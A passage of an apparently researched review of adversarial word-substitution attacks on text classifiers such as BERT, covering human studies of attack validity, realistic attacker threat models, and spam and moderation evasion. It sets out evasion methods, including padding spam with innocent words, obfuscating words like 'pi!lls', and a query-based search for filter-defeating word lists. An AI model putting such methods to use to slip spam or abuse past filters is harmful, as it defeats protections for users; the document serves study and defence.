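| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
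| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Almost all of the fall in the success rate came from the requirements on meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word threshold, the success rate on the Yelp reviews rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%.

The lenient filters had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, had a higher reported success rate than the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues because it accepted worse substitutes, not because it was better at finding weaknesses. When Morris and colleagues applied the same filters to both search methods, the older one succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

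The low success rates in the table show how well these particular searches do under a cautious filter, not the true rate of valid attacks. A threshold set at the average rating also rejects good substitutions that score lower. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, although they were even more critical of the attacks. A filter that recognised meaning better would let more valid attacks through.

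### An estimate that almost no attack is valid

Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks on BERT models that sorted news items by topic and Yelp reviews by sentiment. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 substitutions, each highlighted in an excerpt of about 11 words, and asked whether the meaning had survived. Workers answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 was "somewhat agree". TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions scored above 5. BAE, which uses a language model to suggest words that would fit in the gap, did worst, with 3%, even though its filter required a high similarity score for the sentence. Hauser and colleagues point out that a word can fit the context without meaning the same thing.

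Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every substitution in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of single substitutions that pass. With $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. For two words the chance is about 6%, and for three it is just over 1%. Summed over the actual numbers of changes, the estimate was around 4% for TextFooler and around 1% for BAE, so 96% to 99% of the successful attacks failed the test.

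The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they aren't, but argue that the estimated share of valid attacks is if anything too high, since readers probably become less tolerant as the number of changes grows. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts may be easier to alter than others, so that good substitutions cluster in them. In the extreme case, where each text has either only good substitutions or only bad ones, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid instead of 4%. Requiring every substitution to pass is also strict, because one odd word doesn't always change a review's meaning.

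Two of their other findings don't depend on the formula. TextFooler replaces words one at a time, and its filter compared each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning could drift further with each replacement. When Hauser and colleagues changed the filter to compare with the original, keeping the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on the news items and from 90% to 49% on the Yelp reviews. They also found that the substitutes were often rare in the model's training data. In the Yelp data, the words TextFooler removed occurred a median of 4,240 times, and their replacements a median of 19 times.

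### Why the filters let bad substitutes through

Part of the problem was the lists that attacks drew their substitutes from. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 substitutions by PWWS, an attack that takes its candidates from the dictionary-like database WordNet. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, and 75.4% were synonyms of it in some other sense. For instance, WordNet would offer "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but the two are synonyms only when someone is pressing for something.

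TextFooler instead uses embeddings to find candidate replacements, and its lists looked worse. Among the 30 nearest candidates for a word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and about 1 in a wrong sense. About 27 had no relation to the word in WordNet. These counts are probably too harsh, because software determined the sense of each word and two words can be interchangeable in a review without being listed as synonyms. But they help explain why the attack depended so much on its filters. Chiang and Lee also found that the grammar checker misses most wrong verb forms, so the stricter version of TextFooler probably still made grammatical errors.

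### What 378 readers found

In the largest study, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-substitution attacks, with their original settings, on sentiment classifiers for IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and recruited 378 adults to judge the results. The texts were at most 50 words long. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order. For each text, they labelled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw four more altered texts next to the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4.

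| Attack | Correct sentiment label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA (a faster version of Alzantot's attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
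| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Participants put 28.14% of the altered texts in the wrong class, the figure Dyrmishi and colleagues stress, but also 11.22% of the untouched texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The differences between attacks matter more than the average. Error rates for the top four attacks in the table did not differ significantly from those for the originals, while for BAE and CLARE readers' accuracy was close to chance. Both, like BERT-Attack, use a language model to suggest words that fit the context. Such words can reverse a review's meaning and still leave it in good English, which probably explains why BAE was one of the least suspicious attacks and also one of the least valid.

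Readers found 60.33% of the altered texts suspicious, and even for the least suspicious attack the rate was more than double that for the original texts. When readers knew how many words had been changed, they identified 52.38% of the changed words. Attacks that changed more words made the texts more suspicious and their meaning less clear, but did not make the label less accurate.

Participants read at the start of the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, and half the texts in the first part were altered. Someone scrolling through reviews has no such warning. The false alarms on the original texts partly show how wary the participants were, so the gap of 39 points between altered and original texts is better evidence than the 60.33% alone. The result is still close to that of Morris and colleagues, whose workers suspected 57% of altered sentences and 18.6% of real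 ones. A more serious limit is that all the texts were short English reviews. Sentiment is a coarse label that often survives clumsy wording, and the study doesn't show how well the meaning of a threat, a false news story or a legal document would survive the same changes.

Readers chose the original label even more often in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021). Independent readers still found the original sentiment in 93% of the film reviews with which TextFooler had fooled a classifier. The study averaged several readers' ratings for each review, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. It also asked people to fool the same classifier by replacing one word at a time while preserving the meaning and grammar. They succeeded about half the time, but only 58% of their successful attacks kept the original sentiment.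 Replacing single words may be a poor way to rewrite a text, even for someone who understands it.

TextFooler's changes preserved the overall verdict in 93% of reviews, while Hauser and colleagues estimated that every changed word kept its meaning in 4% of texts. These figures are compatible because a review can keep its verdict even if some of its details change. A writer of fake reviews may only care about the verdict, but someone who wants to spread a particular false claim also needs the details to survive.

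Later papers did not always check with human readers. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers, treats TextFooler and BERT-Attack as preserving meaning because an automatic similarity score stayed above 0.98. In *PromptRobust* (2023), which applies similar attacks to chatbot prompts, five human evaluators judged 100 prompts and found at least 85% acceptable. The substitutions can be improved, however. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that both human raters and GPT-4 preferred its substitutions to those of older attacks.

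### Whether an attack also has to read naturally

The critics agree that an attack must preserve the message, but they disagree about how natural it has to sound. Dyrmishi and colleagues want researchers to make human perception a main criterion of success, because fake news, spam and phishing have to get past a filter and then influence a person. They argue that a text readers find unnatural is no real threat. They give the example of an altered fake news story that fools a detector but mentions a "Donald Hobo", whom no reader will take for a real politician.

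In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) rank fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries above small changes, fluency and good grammar. Their attacker wants to get an abusive message past a filter. In their example, a synonym attack on a crude joke changes "toaster" to "wassailer", which ruins the joke. Putting a space inside the swear word and adding "peace peace peace" at the end looks ridiculous, but readers still get the joke.

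Each side concedes part of the other's case. Chen and colleagues say that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and that naturalness should give way only when it conflicts with more important goals. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the threat model. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which attacker to picture. Dyrmishi and colleagues' view fits attackers who must deceive their readers, such as phishers, writers of fake reviews and fake news, and the student with the essay. Chen and colleagues' view fits attackers whose readers only need to understand them, such as people who post abuse, and spammers whose customers already want what they are selling. Spammers with a less willing audience fall in between.

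Word-substitution attacks don't suit phishers or people posting abuse well. Even for the four attacks that kept the sentiment best, readers suspected between 46.5% and 63.9% of the texts, which is a problem for phishers. The attacks also often damaged the details of the message, which both groups need to keep. The kind of attacker researchers assume also affects which attacks they study. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that alter characters because people notice them easily and a spelling checker can often undo them, but only the spelling checker would matter to someone posting abuse.

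## Whether anyone gains from fooling a sentiment or entailment classifier

An attack can preserve a review's meaning and still be useless because nobody wants the classifier to get that review wrong. Chen and colleagues raised this complaint about earlier research first, before their objection to unnoticeable changes. They wrote that researchers claimed to expose security problems but mostly tested their attacks on tasks unrelated to security.

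### The tasks in eleven attack papers

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues list the tasks that eleven earlier attack papers used, from 2018 to 2021. Their table has twelve rows because one paper appears twice.

| Task | Papers that tested it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 11 |
| Entailment | 9 |
| Sorting news by topic | 8 |
| Fake news | 2 |
| Hate speech | 1 |

Only three of the eleven papers included fake news or hate speech detection, and none included spam detection. The other eight tested no model that a spammer, troll or propagandist would need to evade.

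Eleven papers is a small sample, and most of them cover attacks that substitute words or rephrase sentences. Research on attacks that change characters had more to do with security. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) lists nine such attacks. Two target toxic-language detectors and one targets a fake-news detector. A fourth, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), targets toxicity filters as well as sentiment classifiers.

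Sentiment and entailment were practical choices because anyone can download the datasets, which are already labelled. In the Yelp data, reviews with one or two stars count as negative and those with four or five as positive, so the reviewers' own ratings supply the labels. With only two labels, the researcher also knows which wrong answer to aim for, and a volunteer can quickly check whether an altered review still sounds negative. Hate speech is harder to judge because someone has to decide what separates it from merely offensive speech.

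Once the first papers had used these datasets, later researchers had a strong reason to reuse them. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used the same test examples as Jin and colleagues, including the fake news, so it could report that on Yelp reviews the attack of Alzantot and colleagues cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to 31.0%, TextFooler to 6.6% and BERT-ATTACK to 5.1%. Anyone who switched to spam would have had to rerun the older attacks before claiming an improvement. But shared data didn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers recognised the original sentiment less often in BERT-ATTACK's texts than in TextFooler's.

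### The security claims in the introductions

Chen and colleagues say that most earlier work claims to reveal security issues, but the introductions to five of the word-substitution papers in their table are more varied.

Jin and colleagues write in their first paragraph that adversarial examples raise "serious concerns regarding the security and integrity" of machine-learning algorithms. In the next sentence they give a different motive, that adding such examples to the training data can make a model more robust. They don't describe anyone who would carry out the attack.

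Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, emphasize security more. They cite an attack on Google's toxic-comment detector, say people increasingly worry about the security of widely used systems such as spam filters and malware detectors, and conclude that research on text attacks is becoming more important. But they test their attack on two collections of film reviews and on the entailment pairs that Bowman and colleagues built from photo captions.

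Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, took more care over what the attacker can see. They call it unrealistic to assume access to confidence scores, so their method uses only the predicted label. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, giving up after 30% of the words. It then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the label wrong, and searches for closer synonyms for the rest. The method resembles the image attack by Brendel and colleagues, but it was applied to sentiment, topic and entailment datasets, where even an attacker with this realistic level of access has no evident reason to fool the classifier.

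The other two introductions make no security claim. Alzantot and colleagues want to encourage research on more robust models, and Li, Ma and colleagues say the ultimate goal is reliable and robust networks. So Chen and colleagues' generalisation looks too strong for these five papers, although all five present their methods as attacks. Some of the security language may be a convention, since researchers who find a problem interesting for its own sake may still open with a practical danger because they expect reviewers to want one.

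Li, Ji and colleagues made the strongest claim, at a security conference. They call both sentiment analysis and toxic content detection security-sensitive applications. Their reason for including sentiment analysis is that recommendation systems classify reviews and comments as positive or negative and use the results to rank films and products. They also fooled commercial sentiment services, including Amazon's, which shows that an outsider can attack such a system but not who would profit from doing so.

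This work continued after the criticism. *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes an attack on a Twitter sentiment classifier. It cites Hauser and colleagues as evidence that BERT is difficult to attack, and repeats the claim that BERT-Attack preserves meaning.

### People who might want the wrong answer

Suppose a shopping site ranks products partly by how positive their reviews sound. A dishonest seller can post fake praise, and a dishonest rival can post fake complaints. Both want the classifier to classify their reviews correctly. The seller would also like the site to count genuine complaints as praise, but can't edit them because customers wrote them.

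A perturbation helps only someone who wants shoppers to read one opinion and the software to record the opposite. A rival might post apparent praise that counts against the product, so that the seller never reports it, but an ordinary hostile review would lower the ranking and put off shoppers too. Many sites also ask reviewers for a star rating, so they hardly need a classifier to guess the sentiment. The classifiers in the Yelp experiments were predicting such ratings. A fake reviewer does need to fool the system that decides whether a review is genuine, but that is a different task, which Chen and colleagues list separately as a security problem.

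Someone who criticises a government or an employer has a better reason to fool a sentiment classifier, if that government or employer uses one to find hostile posts. Alsmadi and colleagues note that autocratic countries regard social networks as threats or weapons. The critic wants people to understand the complaint but the software to score it as harmless, so writing something cheerful instead would defeat the purpose. But much like someone evading moderation, the critic has sympathetic readers and a free choice of words. The critic also can't query the monitoring software.

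An attacker has a more obvious way to profit from software that trades shares based on the sentiment of the news. Here too, a different text usually works better than a perturbed one. A fraudster who wants a share price to rise can invent good news, which may mislead human traders as well as the software. If the fraudster instead alters bad news so that the classifier scores it as good, any trader who reads it still has a reason to sell.

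The exception is a company that has to announce poor results. It can't change the facts, but it chooses every word of the announcement, and it might want trading software to score the text as more positive than a human reader would. This attacker fits the word-substitution experiments better than most, because it can use synonyms but has to preserve the message and sound normal.

Trading firms have no reason to let outsiders query their models, so the company would have to practise on a model of its own and hope that the result carried over. Jin and colleagues tested how often such results carry over by giving altered film reviews that had fooled one classifier to two others with different designs. Depending on the pair, the second classifier still labelled between 74.9% and 90.2% of the reviews correctly. A company that publishes its results once a quarter can't make many attempts, and different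 trading firms may use different models.

An automatic fact-checker can retrieve evidence about a claim and use an entailment classifier to determine whether the claim follows from the evidence or contradicts it. Someone spreading a falsehood would want the label to change from "contradicts" to "follows", or at least to "neither". Alzantot and colleagues' attack similarly tried to turn contradiction into entailment or the reverse.

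Writing a different text is only a partial substitute in this case. A propagandist who doesn't mind which lie succeeds can switch to another, perhaps one too new or too vague for the system to have evidence about, but a person who needs a particular lie to spread has to reword it. This is the best case for a real attacker on an entailment classifier, but it gives limited support to the experiments, because captions about dogs and runners are very different from disputed claims. Small changes in wording also matter more in entailment than in sentiment. Jin and colleagues give the example of evidence about a kid in a red hat who is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, so a classifier should change its answer after that substitution.

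Jin and colleagues also attacked a fake-news detector, which plenty of people would like to fool. Their attack used 4,403 queries per article and cut the accuracy of their BERT classifier from 97.8% to 19.3%. However, they found it easy to get a real article labelled fake and much harder to get a fake one labelled real, which is what a writer of fake news needs. Someone trying to suppress a true story would want it labelled fake, but can't normally edit another person's article. The accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it overstates the danger from writers of fake news, the attackers most people would have in mind.

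### Reasons that need no attacker

The main reply to this criticism is that much of the research doesn't need an attacker. Scientists often study simplified problems whose assumptions they know are false, because those problems are easier to understand. An unsolved research problem can be worth working on even if it poses no threat to anyone.

The critics largely agree that adversarial examples have uses besides security. Chen and colleagues list three: testing how a model copes with unfamiliar inputs, explaining its decisions and improving its training. They say synonym attacks can be very useful for all three if researchers craft the examples properly. Gilmer and colleagues exempt work on defences motivated by better generalisation or the imitation of biology, and recommend presenting defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow's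 footnote defending basic research goes only a little further, and it covers only work that reveals something fundamental about neural networks.

Generalisation is the most straightforward of these reasons. Researchers usually draw their test data from the same source as their training data, so a model can score well by using patterns that don't hold elsewhere. If it classifies a film review differently when "spotless" replaces "perfect", it has a fault that its overall accuracy doesn't show, whoever wrote the sentence. But an attack searches for errors, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's substitutes were rare in the training data, which suggests that many of its errors would seldom come up. Misreading one film review does little harm, so a search for the worst case is less useful here than where a single failure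 is serious.

Attacks can also help explain a model. On Yelp reviews averaging 157 words, BERT-Attack changed only 4.1% of the words, or about six per review. Li, Ma and colleagues infer that the classifier relies on a few words, unlike a human reader. This is plausible, but it depends on the altered review keeping its meaning. If one of the six changes reversed the meaning, the classifier's new label may have been correct.

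The evidence that the attacks improve training is weaker. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to a training set of 25,000. The retrained classifier got nearly all of those 1,000 right but was no harder to attack on new reviews. Jin and colleagues had slightly better results when they retrained BERT on altered texts. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on entailment. The attack also had to change more words, but it still succeeded most of the time. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a system to rephrase a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. Adding its output to the training data made classifiers more robust to changes in sentence structure.

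A further argument is that the simple problem is contained in every harder one. An attacker who may rewrite a text freely may also swap a few synonyms. So if $S$ is the set of changes in the experiment and $S'$ is a larger set that includes all of them, the attacker with more freedom can do at least as much damage:

$$\max_{\delta \in S'} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \ge \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

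The inequality is correct, but it doesn't support defences, because a model that withstands every change in $S$ may still fail against another change in $S'$. It also assumes that both attackers face the same classifier and can find the damaging changes equally well. TextFooler's attacker sees confidence scores and sends hundreds of queries, while a troll may see only whether a post went up. The troll has more freedom to change the text but less information, so neither attacker's problem is a special case of the other's. The classifiers also differ. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, older attacks that had done well on reviews got at most 2.2% of spam past a filter that returned only its decisions.

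The reply therefore works for researchers who claimed only to study robustness, such as Alzantot and colleagues and Li, Ma and colleagues. It doesn't justify Zang and colleagues' move from worries about spam filters to experiments on film reviews. Zang and colleagues also mention robustness and explaining models as aims, and their results could still be valuable for those.

### How the purpose changes the experiment

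Researchers who want to improve their own model have its parameters, so Chen and colleagues argue that they should have white-box access. This makes a practical difference. Without the parameters, TextFooler needs roughly 200 queries to rank the words of a 215-word film review, before it has tried a single substitute. In the white-box version of TextBugger, the importance of a word $x_i$ is the gradient of the model's confidence in the correct label $y$:

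$$C_{x_i} = \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One gradient calculation covers every word, so ranking the words takes much less computation, though the gradient doesn't find good synonyms. A low query count, which several of the papers present as an achievement, matters far less to someone who owns the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks which assume access to confidence scores but not parameters may have limited value. Real attackers usually have less access than that, while the model's owner has more. This is a good reason not to make such attacks the standard, but there are exceptions. Li, Ji and colleagues found commercial services that do return confidence scores, and an outside researcher who wants to audit one has no other access. Black-box tests also work on models of any design, which makes the models easier to compare. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some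 researchers choose to test a model from the outside even when they could look at its parameters.

Chen and colleagues consider small changes a secondary concern in security but important when the altered texts will serve as training data, because the researcher needs to know the correct label. Jin and colleagues gave each altered text the label of its original, so any change that reversed the meaning would have trained the classifier on a wrong label. Validity is therefore at least as important for training as for a real attack, and many of the BAE and CLARE texts that misled Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers would make poor training examples.

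The question of who would attack returns when someone has to decide whether to use a defence. In a section of the 2018 critique that gives a separate view, Goodfellow argues that researchers should approximate the conditions in which a model will operate. It is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Suppose that a share $p$ of the inputs comes from attackers. A defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by $c$ percentage points and raises it on attacked ones by $g$. It improves accuracy overall only if

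$$p\,g > (1 - p)\,c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{c + g}$$

The threshold was 7.1% for one defended image classifier that Gilmer and colleagues discuss. If nobody attacks a film-review classifier, $p$ is zero, and any defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes the classifier worse.

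## How spammers and moderation evaders change text, and what access they have

Email filters face attackers constantly, unlike film-review classifiers, which may never face one. By 2004 most email was spam, and spammers earned nothing from the messages that a filter stopped. Spam researchers therefore described real attackers, and asked how much those attackers could see, more than a decade before the word-substitution papers appeared.

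### Adding innocent words

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes two tricks that had fooled spam filters. Spammers added words typical of legitimate email, and they broke up words typical of spam with stray punctuation. When the filters' owners learned to detect these tricks, the spammers switched to new ones.

Both tricks exploit the way a simple filter adds up evidence. The naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, gives each word a weight that depends on how often the word occurs in each kind of email:

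$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The filter gives a word a positive weight if it is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate email. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

In an example with invented numbers, "pills" appears in 12% of spam and 1% of legitimate email, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 12, or about 2.5. "Meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 5% of legitimate email, so its weight is about −0.9. "Cheap" has a weight of 1.4, "online" 0.5, "attached" −0.8 and "thesis" −1.0, and the filter blocks any email that scores above 2.

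| Message | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cheap pills online | 1.4 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 4.4 | Blocked |
| cheap pi!lls online | 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 | Delivered |
| cheap pills online meeting attached thesis | 4.4 − 0.9 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.7 | Delivered |

The word "pi!lls" was not in the filter's training data, so it adds nothing to the total. The last message keeps every word of the sales pitch but adds three words that outweigh it. Any reader would notice either change but would still understand the offer.

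Dalvi and colleagues treat the spammer as someone who compares costs with benefits. Let $W(x, x')$ be the cost of changing message $x$ into $x'$, and let $\Delta U$ be what the spammer gains when the filter delivers a message that it would have blocked. The spammer finds the cheapest change that gets the message through, and makes it only if

$$W(x, x') < \Delta U$$

Spammers also won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Their own goal therefore limits how much they change, whereas in the later word-substitution papers the researcher set the limit by choosing a minimum similarity.

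Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Their naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words per message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, it missed 408. Synonym substitution against a real security target is therefore much older than the attacks on film reviews, and in this experiment it was less effective than adding words. The experiment probably also overstates how well synonym substitution works, because Dalvi and colleagues assumed that any WordNet synonym would keep the meaning. Chiang and Lee later found that most such substitutes fit some other sense of the word.

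A filter designed to handle these changes did far better, missing 93 messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. But the experiments assumed that the spammer knew every weight in the filter and that the filter's owner knew the spammer's costs. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called it unrealistic to give the attacker perfect knowledge.

### What a spammer can learn from verdicts alone

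In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them differently, and it missed 31% less spam. For each filter, they worked out how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

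The first experiments assumed a spammer who can't test messages against the filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their emails with random words. Adding common English words helped, but the spammer needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Choosing words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam worked best. With the right source of ordinary English, 112 words were enough against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter.

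A spammer can do much better by sending test messages and checking whether they arrive, which requires only a user's access to the filter. This search has two stages.

1. Find the boundary. Start with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks. Remove words from the first, then add words from the second, one at a time, until the verdict changes. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold.
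2. Test words. Add a dictionary word to the version that is only just spam, and send it. If it arrives, the word has a negative weight and goes on the list. Repeat with the next word.

Lowd and Meek's attacker can rank words without seeing scores, because the first stage produces a message so close to the threshold that a single word changes whether the filter classifies it as spam. A slower version of the search also compares the good words to find the strongest.

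| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added | Queries | Maximum entropy: words added | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Search for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The more accurate filter was the easier one to fool once the attacker could query it, because it gave some words very large weights.

These query counts are far higher than the 166 per review that TextFooler needed, but the spammer has to build the list only once and can use it on any message. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million past a filter, or one test for every hundred emails delivered. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many.

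A spammer could also run a word-substitution attack once and send the result to millions of people, but a filter can learn to recognise a message that arrives a million times. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related point in a 2022 exchange quoted in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). In Berlin's view, computing an adversarial example is easier for a criminal than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. A list of a thousand good words provides some of that variety, since the spammer can draw a different selection for each email.

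However, the list stops working once the filter is retrained. When Lowd and Meek altered spam with words from the quicker search, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less of it and the maximum entropy filter 99.8% less. After they retrained both filters on examples of the altered spam, the filters blocked about as much as they had originally. This was a simulation with one round of retraining. In practice, retraining works only if the filter's owner can do it faster than spammers can find new words. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds and found that the contest never reached a stable state. Once spammers overuse an innocent word, the filter stops treating it as innocent, so they abandon it, and after a while it becomes useful again.

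Both papers report from experience that spammers added innocent words and disguised suspicious ones ("vi@gra" is Lowd and Meek's example). But the researchers devised the systematic search for the best words themselves, and Lowd and Meek thought that spammers' attacks at the time might be less sophisticated.

### Spam filters on real phones

Most later tests of spam filters ran on a researcher's own computer. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, from September 2026, tests products in public use, including three messaging apps with built-in spam filters and three commercial services that classify text sent by developers. To test the apps, the researchers sent real text messages from one phone to others and checked by hand which ones each app flagged.

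One attack, the reordering trick of Boucher and colleagues, couldn't reach anybody because the messaging software on the sender's phone corrupted the control character before any filter processed the text. In an experiment that feeds text straight into a classifier, the attack would have counted as a threat.

The results for unaltered messages matter at least as much. The best app, Mezo, missed 8% of ordinary spam, and the other two missed 24% and 27%. Of the three commercial services, Spam Hunter missed 85%, OOPSpam missed 69%, and Plino caught 83% but also flagged 65% of legitimate messages. These services were designed for email or text in general, so they may perform worse on text messages. Still, a sender facing a filter that misses a quarter of all spam hardly needs an adversarial attack, because Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack would be enough.

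The researchers used a new SIM card with no history so that filters could detect spam only from the text of a message. In practice, phone companies also look at who is sending, how many messages they send and how similar the messages are, which makes it much easier to catch someone who sends a hundred thousand copies of an advertisement.

The study's threat model still requires the altered message to be imperceptible to the user, although some of the attacks it tests are plainly visible, such as writing "0" for "o". It also forbids any change to links, email addresses and phone numbers. This constraint is closer to what a spammer needs, because a victim who can't follow the link or call the number is no use to the sender. In the study, training spam filters on altered messages protected the filters against other alterations of the same type, but much less against lookalike letters if the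 training hadn't included them.

### People who want to keep a post online

Much of the research on moderation consists of tests that researchers ran themselves, most often on Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. Alsmadi and colleagues list two attacks on it that altered characters and used only its outputs. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues point to a third group, Gröndahl and colleagues, who in 2018 weakened toxicity detectors with simple changes such as typing errors. Google's developers later tested Perspective against that attack. Alecci and colleagues see this as a sign of what worried the company, because ordinary users could carry out the attack, unlike most attacks in the literature.

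Tests like these show that a detector has a weakness, but not that anyone exploits it. Evidence of what users actually do is scarcer, and the best of it is about images. Alecci and colleagues cite research on "stealthy porn", in which social network users got pornographic images past detectors by applying simple image filters. They also cite examples from Instagram of images users had posted that could defeat the software moderators use to read text in pictures.

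*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people working with machine learning. One respondent reported seeing users try out different comments to find out what would trigger the company's abuse and spam models, then share what they had learned so that others could get past the models too. This is one person's account, without a company name or any figures, but the academic threat models leave out this kind of cooperation between users. If 500 users each try two wordings and share the results, the group has made 1,000 queries without any single account making enough to look automated.

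How much each of those users learns depends on the system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe the four layers of spam defence that a Facebook post has to get through.

1. Automation: is a program doing this? This layer stops anyone who sends the system a rapid series of test posts.
2. Access: did the sender obtain the account honestly? It looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen credentials.
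3. Activity: does the account behave like a normal user's? Spammers post faster than other people and have different patterns of contact.
4. Application: does the post itself break the rules? Only here does a classifier judge the content.

A spammer whom Facebook blocks usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The layers also affect one another, so an account that looks slightly suspicious in the second layer may get a lower posting limit in the third. When a layer decides that something is malicious, Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times. Assuming even decision-based access therefore overstates this spammer's access, because the spammer may not be able to tell what the verdict was about.

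This is a company's description of its own defences, with no figures on how well they work. If it is roughly right, the defences affect spammers and people who post abuse differently. Somebody who posts a hateful comment by hand from a real account gives the first three layers nothing to detect. Apruzzese and colleagues say that most violations in the fourth layer should be small in scale and come from real users, and that deep-learning classifiers are most useful there. So an experiment in which one classifier judges one text is closer to the situation of a person posting abuse than to that of a professional spammer, although the person posting abuse still has to work without scores or hundreds of automatic queries.

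### How many queries a system allows

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with their systems. The answers give a rough idea of how realistic the academic assumptions are. Only 4.1% of the respondents' systems gave outsiders what a white-box attack needs, which is the model itself and a way to submit inputs. The share rose to 34.6% when only a way to submit inputs was required. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the minimum that eleven papers on black-box attacks had needed.

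| Queries | Papers needing this many | Systems allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
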